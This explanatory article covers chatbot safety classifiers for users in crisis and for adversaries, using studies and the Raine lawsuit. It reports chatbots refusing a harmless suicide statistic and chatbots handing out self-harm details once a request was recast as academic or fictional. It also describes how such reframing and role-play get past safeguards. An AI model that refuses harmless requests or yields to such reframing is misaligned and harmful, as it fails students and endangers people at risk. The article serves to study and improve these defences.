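# Safety classifiers for sincere users and safety classifiers for adversaries

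## What a safety classifier does and what it assumes about users

A safety classifier, or filter, is a model that reads the messages going into or coming out of an AI system and labels each one acceptable or not. It is separate from the chatbot it monitors and usually much smaller. Companies that run chatbots use filters to identify users who may be suicidal and to keep the chatbot from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Depending on the label, the system lets the message through, blocks it, or responds in another way, such as displaying a helpline number.

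Suppose a chatbot receives two messages. In one, a person writes that they have barely slept for a week and no longer see much point in going on. In the other, a person asks for a laboratory procedure that would help make a dangerous pathogen, and presents it as a routine research question. The operator wants a filter to catch both, but these are different tasks because the first person is writing sincerely and the second may be hiding their purpose.

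The first writer is not hiding anything, and the filter's existence does not affect how the message is worded. The filter can still easily get it wrong, because the message may be vague and many people write similar sentences about a novel or a friend. The second writer chose the wording with the filter in mind and can change it if the first attempt fails. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, writes that sophisticated malicious users know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The first writer needs support and should probably be able to continue the conversation, while the second should not get the procedure.

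### From message to action

An input filter checks what goes to the chatbot before the chatbot answers, and an output filter checks the reply. Neither is enough to catch a reply that looks harmless on its own but is harmful when read with the question that produced it. An exchange classifier handles that case by evaluating the reply together with the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that first assesses the prompt, then checks the reply in batches while the chatbot is generating it.

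The input to a chatbot can include much more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models also cover stored memory, files and web search results. A flag can therefore come from text the user never wrote.

Most filters produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the message looks more like the target category. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the filter. One way to set it is to decide how many harmless conversations the operator is willing to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues did this by fixing a refusal rate on a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

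The response to a flag depends on what the classifier detected. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier fires on Claude.ai, a banner points the user to helplines and trained professionals. Anthropic's current guidance adds a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of crisis. A flag for offensive hacking or dual-use biology on a Fable model usually sends the request to a less capable model, but if the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright.

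Developers also train the chatbot itself to decline dangerous requests and respond with care to people in distress, and they give it standing instructions on the same subjects. A refusal that comes from this training doesn't involve the filter. Users may not be able to tell which of the two produced a refusal, but anyone judging the system needs to. The chatbot may still decline a request that the filter misses, and a good score for its replies in a crisis doesn't measure how often the banner appears. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact analysis of misuse as separate layers, none of which provides perfect defence alone.

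### Four outcomes

Each message ends up in one of four groups, whatever the filter is for. The numbers below are invented and describe one million messages, of which 1,000 come from people in crisis.

| | Message from a person in crisis | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter flags it** | True positive: 950 | False positive (false alarm): 9,990 |
| **Filter passes it** | False negative (miss): 50 | True negative: 989,010 |

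Sensitivity, often called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of true cases that the filter flags, here 950 / (950 + 50), or 95%. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it leaves alone, here 989,010 / (989,010 + 9,990), or 99%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are true cases, here 0.1%.

These look like good numbers, yet most of the flags are wrong. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged messages that are true cases, and here it is 950 / (950 + 9,990), a little under 9%. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

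$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate})}$$

If we move the same filter to a service where 1% of messages come from people in crisis, its positive predictive value rises to about 49%. People often confuse positive predictive value with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes a screening test that comes back positive for about 86% of men with prostate cancer. This does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, although that is a natural inference.

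Whether 9% is acceptable depends on the action the classifier triggers. Showing ten unnecessary banners for every useful one may be fine if a banner is easy to dismiss, but sending the police on ten unnecessary visits for every useful one would not be.

Lowering the threshold turns some misses into true positives and some true negatives into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold as stable properties of a test. This is reasonable in medicine, since a tumour does not change in response to a blood test to avoid detection. It is also roughly reasonable for the person in distress, but not for the person with the disguised request.

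### Sincere users, adversaries and threat models

A sincere user writes what they mean and is not trying to defeat the classifier. An adversary deliberately changes their wording or strategy to get a forbidden result past it. These terms describe how people behave towards the classifier, not whether they are good or bad. A sincere user can ask for something terrible in plain words. A person in real distress who starts rewording a request because the last version failed has become an adversary in this sense, but still needs help.

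A threat model is the set of stated assumptions about who may cause harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a chatbot filter, the goal might be to get detailed instructions for a weapon. The adversary's knowledge might range from nothing to a complete description of the filter. Capabilities include how many attempts the adversary can make and whether they can automate them. The paper recommends assuming that the adversary understands how the defence works, because a developer cannot count on keeping the design secret.

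Without these assumptions, a claim that a filter is robust is hard to test. The claim is either too vague to be proved wrong, or false because an attacker with unlimited powers could defeat the filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise treats attack success rates as meaningful only under a defined threat model, and as not directly comparable across different ones. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack outside the stated threat model may be useful research, but it does not break the defence, because the developers never claimed to stop it.

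A non-goal is something a developer says a component is not designed to do. For example, Anthropic does not expect its cybersecurity safeguards to block all low-risk, routine defensive work, and on the crisis side, it does not intend Claude to diagnose or treat medical conditions. A threat model and a list of non-goals both limit what counts as a failure of the component, but they do not make the excluded harm less likely.

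### Expected cost and worst case

For sincere users, the designer's problem is one of averages. Messages arrive from some distribution $D$ that the filter does not influence. Each miss has a cost $c_m$ and each false alarm a cost $c_f$. With a base rate $\pi$, the expected cost per message is

$$\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})\,c_m + (1-\pi)\,(1-\text{specificity})\,c_f$$

and the designer wants the filter and threshold that make this as small as possible. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, works out what that means for a single message. If $p$ is the probability that the message is a true case, flagging costs $(1-p)\,c_f$ on average and passing costs $p\,c_m$. So the filter should flag whenever

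$$p \geq \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag any message with at least a 1% chance of being harmful, even if it is very probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

The rule so far assumes that a correct flag does no harm, but whether it does depends on how the system responds. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis, and may itself be a harm. If a correct flag does harm $c_h$, the denominator becomes $c_f + c_m - c_h$. Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 99, and a correct flag that ends the conversation does 90. The threshold then rises from 1% to 10%. If the response is as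 harmful as a miss, there is no reason to flag anyone. A threshold chosen for a gentle banner is therefore wrong for a hard block, even with the same filter and the same users.

In practice, $p$ also has to be a real probability in live traffic, but developers often train on sets with a much higher share of true cases than live traffic has. Elkan gives the correction, which can be very large. A score of 0.9 from a filter trained on a half-and-half mixture corresponds to a probability of just under 1% when the true base rate is 0.1%. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that true cases in live traffic look like true cases in the training set. This is roughly right for people in distress, though language changes and new groups of users arrive.

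An adversary breaks the assumption on purpose. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between two players, in which the data change in response to the classifier. Methods for coping with ordinary drift do not cover this, since they only let the data change over time. In the paper's model, the adversary alters only malicious messages, and only when it gains more by fooling the filter than it loses by altering the message. For example, a spammer will not disguise an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling anything. A filter can therefore be useful even if it can be beaten, provided that beating it takes away enough of the spammer's gain.

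We can put the two design problems side by side. Write $C(f(x), y)$ for the cost of the decision that filter $f$ makes on message $x$ with true label $y$. For sincere users the designer solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,C(f(x), y)\,\big]$$

and for adversaries

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} C(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of versions of the message that the sender could use. For a harmless message, $A(x)$ contains only the message itself. The second expression adapts one from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trace problems of this type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximum is the attacker's job and the outer minimum is the designer's.

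Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where $A(x)$ can be a well-defined set of tiny changes to pixels. Text has no such boundary. $A(x)$ contains every rewording, or every plan spread over several messages, that would still get the adversary a usable answer, and nobody can list them all. This makes the second problem much harder both to solve and to measure. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, while designers have to approximate the worst case by searching for attacks. The worst failure they find is a lower limit on the true worst case. Random testing helps little because an adversary does not search at random, and a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

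If an adversary sends the filter with 95% sensitivity 20 different versions of a request, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one gets through about 64% of the time. The chance is probably higher in practice, because a real adversary learns from each block. But repetition helps the filter detect a sincere user's crisis. Someone who mentions the same crisis in three messages will see the banner if the filter flags any one of them.

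A successful attack can also work on requests other than the one it was made for. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets an AI system to provide what its safeguards are meant to withhold, and a universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain. In the formula above, the adversary finds a new disguise for every message, but an adversary with a universal jailbreak can reuse one strategy and share it with people who could not have found it themselves.

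| | Filter for sincere users | Filter for adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Messages from people in distress, real or simulated, and harmless messages that resemble them | Examples generated from written rules, and attacks found in testing |
| Costly error | A missed crisis; also a false alarm, if the response is intrusive | A miss that the adversary can repeat or share |
| Response to a flag | Helplines or a safety plan, usually with the conversation still open | Block, pause, or switch to a less capable model |
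| Measure of success | Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value on realistic traffic | How rarely attacks succeed under a stated threat model, at a tolerable refusal rate on harmless traffic |

The right-hand column includes the refusal rate because nearly everyone who meets a filter against adversaries is sincere. The harm of blocking a student with a question about viruses is still an ordinary expected loss, averaged over users. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Two months later it narrowed the filter, which in its tests cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

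## Working out who will send the messages

Before choosing a filter, an operator should write a threat model that covers every kind of user, not only attackers. It should describe what each kind wants, knows and can retry, as well as the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, and who bears them. A bank's coding assistant and a general chatbot open to teenagers can need different filters even when they run on the same model.

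A list of forbidden topics can't replace working out who will send the messages. A 15-year-old in crisis, the friend who is worried about her, a nurse and a novelist may all ask about suicide, and the operator wants each of them handled differently. In a 2025 study summarised by Saltz and Leibowicz, RAND researchers found that Gemini would not give the number of people who die by suicide in the United States each year, a harmless statistic that a student might need. ChatGPT and Claude gave direct answers to some questions about how lethal different methods are, which may be dangerous for a person at risk.

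What users know about a filter and whether they can retry matter because the filter's measured error rates hold only while users are not adapting to it. A person in distress can be at risk and evading the filter at the same time, so users cannot always be sorted into sincere people and adversaries, with one filter for each group.

### Accidental and deliberate evasion

When people in distress evade a classifier, they often do so by accident. Teenagers use slang, and people who feel ashamed may only hint at what is wrong. Saltz and Leibowicz describe two themes that clinicians listen for, feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people, and someone can express either without mentioning death.

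Users of moderated social media platforms have invented substitutes for words about suicide so that their posts stay up. Someone who learned those substitutes there may type them to a chatbot out of habit and evade its filter without meaning to. Crisis datasets, such as the one from the health technology company Verily, therefore have to deal with coded language.

Better training data can fix much of this, because these users are not reacting to the filter. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is building separate filters meant to recognise indirect, ambiguous and metaphorical requests for help with suicide. According to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*, the institute will review the project after a year by counting the situations in which the filters correctly detect distress and measuring the rate of false positives. Those are sensible measures for accidental evasion,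 but they don't show what happens when a blocked user tries something else.

People in distress also evade classifiers on purpose, and they can have good reasons to hide what they feel. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some avoid helplines because they fear that someone will send the police or commit them to a psychiatric hospital. Others distrust institutions because of past experiences, and some want information they expect the chatbot to refuse. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described using role-play to get round a chatbot's safeguards while he was actively suicidal.

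A user's behavior after a refusal is the clearest sign of deliberate evasion. Someone who writes in slang will probably keep using it, while someone who is evading may repeat the request with a new reason. This is only evidence, though, because a sincere user, such as a nurse, will also respond to a refusal by explaining why she is asking.

Evaders differ in skill as well. An organised attacker can automate attempts, spread them over many accounts and share whatever works. A person in crisis usually works alone and by hand, perhaps with a trick they saw online, but may still make many attempts, coming back every day for months.

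As in the earlier example, a person in crisis who sends 20 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one past a filter with 95% sensitivity. The filter is also practically certain to flag at least one. So the system can have ample evidence of a crisis and still give the answer, unless a flag on one message changes how it treats later ones.

### When the stated purpose changes

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested whether chatbots still take such evidence into account later in a conversation. They wrote two scripts by hand, one about self-harm and one about suicide. In each, the user first asked for help hurting themselves, then presented the same inquiry as academic or hypothetical without taking back the original statement. They ran the scripts on six systems: the paid and free versions of ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Gemini Flash 2.0,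 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Pi.

All of the systems resisted at first, but four of the six went on to fail the self-harm test and two failed the suicide test. Paid ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity failed both and gave detailed information. Gemini and Claude failed only on self-harm, while Pi and the free version of ChatGPT-4o passed both tests. (Schoene and Canca write in their introduction that five systems failed at least one test, but their results list four.)

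The exact counts deserve little weight because Schoene and Canca had no fixed rule for what counted as a failure and adjusted the wording slightly for some systems. They scored Claude as failing on self-harm even though it gave only general academic information, with no explicit methods. The two worst cases matter more, because in them a new stated purpose overrode an explicit statement of intent from a few messages earlier.

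Schoene and Canca doubt that the chatbots had forgotten the earlier statement, because the chatbots seemed to remember the rest of the conversation. Their other explanation is that the models gave the academic purpose more weight than the stated intent. They tested finished products from the outside, so they could only guess at the mechanism, and their results can't distinguish a failure of the chatbot's training from a failure of a filter.

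How much should a stated purpose count? Bayes' rule gives a way to think about it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{at risk})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not at risk})}$$

Suppose that 2% of the people who ask a chatbot about suicide methods are at risk themselves. (All the numbers here are invented.) Half of the people at risk give research or fiction as their reason, as do 90% of the others. Given that reason, the probability that a user is at risk falls from 2% to about 1.1%. Suppose also that 40% of the people at risk said earlier in the conversation that they wanted to die, and that only 0.5% of the others said anything similar. If a user gives that reason and also said earlier that they wanted to die, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability that they are at risk is about 48%.

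The stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can offer it, whereas few people say they want to die unless they are at risk. If the operator flags requests at 10%, a filter that reads only the latest message uses the 1.1% figure and lets the request through, while one that reads the whole conversation uses the 48% figure and stops it.

These tests used older models. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, and reports that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the chatbots had improved on single, explicit messages about a crisis but consistently failed when the signs emerged gradually. Common Sense Media's tests didn't cover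 a change in the user's stated purpose, so they don't settle whether the newer models would fail there as the older ones did.

OpenAI has described similar weaknesses in its own safeguards. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) says that they work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also acknowledges that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

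These are separate faults. OpenAI planned to tune the classifier's thresholds, which helps if dangerous messages score higher than harmless ones but still fall below the threshold. It doesn't help if a fictional setting lowers the score of a real crisis to that of an ordinary short story, because then no threshold can separate the two. A new threshold also doesn't stop the chatbot's own training from becoming less effective over a long conversation. To address that, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards in long conversations and looking for ways to carry them from one chat to the next.

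### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, drew him away from his family and kept engaging with him after detecting a medical emergency. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it.

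Both sides seem to accept that Adam Raine got past safeguards. His parents say he circumvented them and obtained detailed information, according to Storyboard18, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. The company also argued that he found ways around the warnings, including by presenting a question as fiction. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* adds that OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18.

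The two sides disagree mainly about the workarounds, which OpenAI treats as misuse by the user and the parents blame on the design. The parents allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse outright with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never quit the conversation, and that in February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. They say their son went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

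If both accounts are roughly right, the case resembles the example of the 20 requests. The system repeatedly responded to signs of a crisis, and the dangerous answers still got through. However the courts rule on OpenAI's argument, terms of use are a poor threat model. A general chatbot will have suicidal teenagers among its users, and a rule against using it for self-harm doesn't stop them from doing so.

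On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since OpenAI argues that stricter product liability rules do not apply to a service.

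Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints describe some guardrails as easy to circumvent. On this view, a guardrail that is easy to circumvent is a fault in the product, even if the user circumvents it on purpose.

### Refuse firmly or keep talking

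One way to handle a person in distress who evades safeguards is to treat them as an adversary. Schoene and Canca argue that once a user discloses an intention to harm themselves or others, the chatbot should switch to protections that are much harder to undo, so that giving a new reason for asking would not be enough. They would apply the same rule to planned shootings, explosives and violence against a partner. Part of their argument is that suicidal impulses can pass, so, as Canca says in Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions*, "there is merit in delaying the information."

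A filter can therefore do some good even if the person could eventually find the information elsewhere. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that the rule does nothing about people who never disclose their intent. It may even lead more people to hide it, because a teenager who gets locked out for being honest has a reason to start the next conversation with a cover story. The system then loses its best chance to offer help.

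The other answer is to treat the person as a patient and keep the conversation open. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. For some of them, the chatbot may be the only support available at that moment. A hotline number is not a safety plan, and how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study in which four licensed mental health professionals listed five things a chatbot should do in a crisis, including inviting the person to keep talking. Few of the six chatbots in that study consistently did so.

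The Raines' allegations are the main reason to hesitate about keeping the conversation open. They claim that ChatGPT harmed their son partly by continuing to talk with him, which deepened his dependence and displaced the people around him. They also call it contradictory to tell a chatbot to keep engaging on self-harm but not to reinforce it. The clinical case for an open conversation is based largely on what trained humans do, and a chatbot that agrees too readily could make things worse.

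Still, the two answers conflict less than they appear to, because the system can withhold information without ending the conversation. After a disclosure, it can refuse to give details of methods for the rest of the conversation, whatever reason the user gives, and go on talking about everything else. It can ask what has happened, and help the user contact a relative, a friend or a professional. Some novelists will have to go without a realistic detail because they also mentioned a bad week, but that seems a small loss compared with a death.

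The operator still has to make a difficult choice about how long the restriction should last. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, so a permanent restriction would often last longer than the danger. But if the restriction ends with the conversation, the user can escape it by opening a new one. Carrying it over for a limited time would be a reasonable compromise, but it requires the operator to store very sensitive information about the user.

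### A worked threat model

A general chatbot might be open to anyone aged 13 or over with a free account. Users state their own age, and the operator should assume that some lie, so it can't rely only on protections for minors. The operator also accepts that it will not try to identify a person who gives no sign of distress and asks only for ordinary facts.

The costs in the table are judgements, and another operator might reasonably set them differently. The rows describe how someone is behaving at a given moment, so one person can move between rows in an evening. Human review for threats to other people follows the practice OpenAI described in August 2025, and the other responses are suggestions.

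| User | What they want | What they know and can retry | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager in crisis who says so | Relief, or someone to listen | Not thinking about the filter; may return daily | Possibly a death | Small for a banner, larger if the chat ends | Show a helpline and safety plan; keep talking |
| Person in crisis who uses slang or hints | The same | Unaware of the filter; repeats the same kind of wording | Possibly a death | An awkward question | Ask what they mean; offer a helpline |
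| Person in crisis who hides it | Information on methods, perhaps company too | Has learned what leads to a refusal; retries by hand, sometimes for months | Possibly a death | A writer loses some detail | Withhold methods whatever the stated purpose; keep talking and involve other people |
| Student, novelist, nurse or worried friend | Facts, a believable story or advice | Mostly unaware; explains themselves if refused | None, as there is nothing to catch | Lost help, which for the friend may delay care for someone else | Answer, without details that would help someone act |
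| Teenager testing the limits | Something shocking to show friends | Copies tricks from the internet; soon gives up | Usually low, unless the trick spreads | Annoyance | Refuse briefly |
| Person planning to hurt someone | Practical help | Varies; may state the plan openly or disguise it | Injury or death of others | An innocent user faces a ban or the police | Refuse; send to human review |
| Organised attacker | Help with weapons or hacking | Studies the filter; automates attempts over many accounts | Possibly catastrophic, and others can repeat it | Researchers and students lose legitimate help | Block; look for patterns across accounts |

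## Building a filter for people in distress

Someone with clinical training has to decide which messages need a response before anyone can collect examples of a crisis. The developer then gathers or simulates such messages, clinicians label them, and the developer builds a model and sets its threshold. Finally, the operator decides what happens when the filter flags a message. Mistakes in the early steps are hard to repair. If clinicians label every sad message an emergency, for example, changing the threshold won't make the filter distinguish sadness from danger.

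### Deciding what counts as a crisis

Many messages that mention suicide or death do not come from someone in crisis. People write about an attempt they survived years ago, ask how to help a friend, or say they are dying of embarrassment. Other people are in danger and mention neither. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose filters handle both cases badly because their developers optimise them to detect sensitive topics. Such a filter may mistake a past episode of self-harm for a present intention, and overlook early or indirect signs that someone is getting worse.

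MindGuard is a pair of small filters from the health company Sword Health. Farinhas and colleagues developed its categories with clinical psychologists. A message is safe if it shows no imminent risk to anyone. It counts as self-harm if it suggests that the writer may hurt themselves, even through indirect signs such as extreme hopelessness about the future. Harm to others covers threats against particular people and the abuse or neglect of a dependant.

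The two kinds of harm have separate labels because clinicians have different duties for each. A clinician assesses a suicidal patient's risk and makes a safety plan with them. A credible threat against someone else, or a sign of child abuse, can oblige the clinician to protect the victim or report the case.

The safe category contains a lot of painful material, including depression, past trauma and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work". In the training data, it even includes passive suicidal thoughts (a wish to be dead without any intention of acting on it) if the person also has strong protective factors. These are things that make an attempt less likely, such as close family ties or ongoing treatment.

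Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that runs from self-injury without any wish to die, through passive and active thoughts of suicide, to planning and an attempt. A yes-or-no filter has to draw a line at one point on this spectrum, and clinicians might disagree about where. The filter also lacks information that clinicians rely on, including the strongest predictor, which is whether the person has attempted suicide before.

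Even clinicians can't predict who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will do so over the next couple of years. So when a developer reports that a filter catches 99% of crises, it means the filter catches 99% of the messages that clinicians think need a response. The figure doesn't measure how many deaths the filter would prevent.

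What developers choose to detect also depends on how they plan to respond. According to Anthropic's published protocol, its detection system is designed to detect suicidal users, users who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide. Under MindGuard's taxonomy, most messages of the last two kinds would be false alarms. Anthropic's choice still makes sense because a flag only brings up a banner, and a worried friend may well want a helpline. But the error rates of the two filters aren't directly comparable, because the filters have different targets.

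The meaning of a message can also depend on what came before it. "I've finally decided, and I feel calmer now" is good news from someone who has been agonising over a job offer, but alarming from someone who wrote an hour ago that they wanted to die. MindGuard therefore takes the whole conversation up to the latest message as input and classifies whether that message calls for a different response. It does not carry anything over from earlier conversations, so it may miss someone who gets slightly worse every day for a month but never sends a message that would be flagged by itself.

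### Finding and labelling examples

Messages from people in crisis are scarce and very private, so developers look for substitutes. Public forum posts are easy to get, but Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, show how badly a filter trained on them can do in a chatbot. They built a self-harm detector at IBM from 40,000 Reddit posts, labeling posts from the SuicideWatch forum as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On posts held out of training, the detector had a recall of 96%, and 98% of its flags were correct.

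Zhang and Ren then ran the detector on 20,000 records from internal chatbot logs, which contained both users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. Recall fell to 36%, and only 30% of the flags were correct. That works out to 32 of 89 true cases caught, with 74 false alarms. Yet the detector's accuracy, the share of all records it labelled correctly, rose from 97% to more than 99%, because nearly all the records were harmless. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored slightly higher.

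Zhang and Ren tested two explanations. One was that chatbots write differently from people. When they used a program to paraphrase the Reddit posts, which was supposed to preserve the meaning, recall dropped from 96% to 70%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the program may have removed some of the distress as well as the human style. In one of the printed examples, the paraphrase leaves out several sentences, including one about feeling alone.

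The other explanation was that people talk to chatbots about far more topics than the two forums covered. A detector trained only on suicidal posts and teenage chatter has no examples showing that a programming question is harmless. To fix this, Zhang and Ren took harmless chatbot records that the detector had wrongly flagged and added them to the training data. One of the retrained versions caught 83 of the 89 cases with only 18 false alarms.

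That is a large improvement, but it may be smaller on another company's chatbot because the new examples came from the same logs as the test. Zhang and Ren also kept only records on which all five annotators agreed, which removes the ambiguous messages that a crisis filter most needs to handle.

Developers can also simulate the messages. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 1,800 messages to test Verily's filter. Half of them express a crisis, with 100 messages for each of nine categories: abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. More than half of the messages contain spelling, grammar or punctuation mistakes, and many use texting shorthand, so that they resemble what people type on a phone.

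The crisis messages are realistically worded, but most are easy to recognise. In 91.1% of them, the writer states the risk explicitly, and only 8.6% contain slang or coded words. The harmless half is even easier to recognise because it consists of routine health messages about things like appointments, insurance, lab results and diet. A filter can tell these from a suicidal message by topic alone, but it can't do that with messages from a novelist or a worried friend.

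Farinhas and colleagues simulated whole conversations to train MindGuard. With clinicians' help, they wrote about 300 scenarios, each describing a patient's background, how the patient communicates and how the risk should develop. One language model played the patient, and another, which could not see the scenario, played the therapist. A third model then labelled the patient's 5,812 messages and marked 38% of them unsafe.

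The labelling model read each conversation to the end before judging its messages, which the finished filter can't do. This should make the labels more accurate, because a vague remark early on may become clear later. But it may train the filter to flag remarks that nobody could have understood at the time.

For testing, Farinhas and colleagues had ten licensed psychologists play patients in 25-minute conversations with a chatbot. Three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of the simulated patients' messages and judged 3.7% of them (about 42) unsafe. About a quarter of the conversations contained at least one unsafe message.

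Clinicians agreed much more closely on Verily's test set than on MindGuard's. Two clinicians labelling Verily's messages reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three psychologists who labelled MindGuard's test set were unanimous on 94.4% of turns, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was only 0.57. This can happen because when nearly every turn is safe, people will agree on most of them even if they are poor at recognising the unsafe ones. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 turns, more than the 42 or so that ended up with an unsafe label.

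The lower agreement probably comes from more realistic material, not from worse clinicians. But it makes error rates harder to interpret, because a filter that flags a turn as unsafe isn't clearly wrong when one of three psychologists also thinks the turn is unsafe and the other two don't.

### How the filters compare

Verily's filter is a large language model with instructions based on clinical reasoning. It first decides whether a message expresses a crisis, then which kind. Nelson and colleagues compared it with two general-purpose filters, OpenAI's moderation model and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, on their own 1,800 messages and on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. Clinicians had corrected 55 of the labels in the second set.

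| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily set | Specificity, Verily set | Sensitivity, NVIDIA set | Specificity, NVIDIA set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

On its own test set, Verily's filter missed 9 of the 900 crises and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's model raised only one false alarm but missed 523 crises, while NVIDIA's missed 217 and raised 220 false alarms.

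Much of this gap may come from what each company built its filter to find. The general-purpose filters don't cover all of Verily's nine categories, and the sensitivity of OpenAI's model ranged from about 10% in one category to 92% in another. The model's sensitivity rose to 88% on NVIDIA's messages, which are only about suicide and self-harm, so the 42% figure is a poor measure of how well it detects suicidal messages. An operator who wants to catch neglect or psychosis still can't rely on a filter that wasn't built to detect them.

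Verily's filter had the highest sensitivity on the NVIDIA set too, but its specificity fell from 99% to 86%, and the three filters' false alarm rates no longer differed significantly. We would expect this if the harmless messages in Verily's own set were too easy. NVIDIA had trained its filter on some of the messages in the NVIDIA set, so that filter's score there may be too high.

The 99% sensitivity is also weak evidence of how well the filter catches hints of a crisis, because only about 80 of Verily's crisis messages were ambiguous. If all nine misses were among those, the filter caught only about 89% of them.

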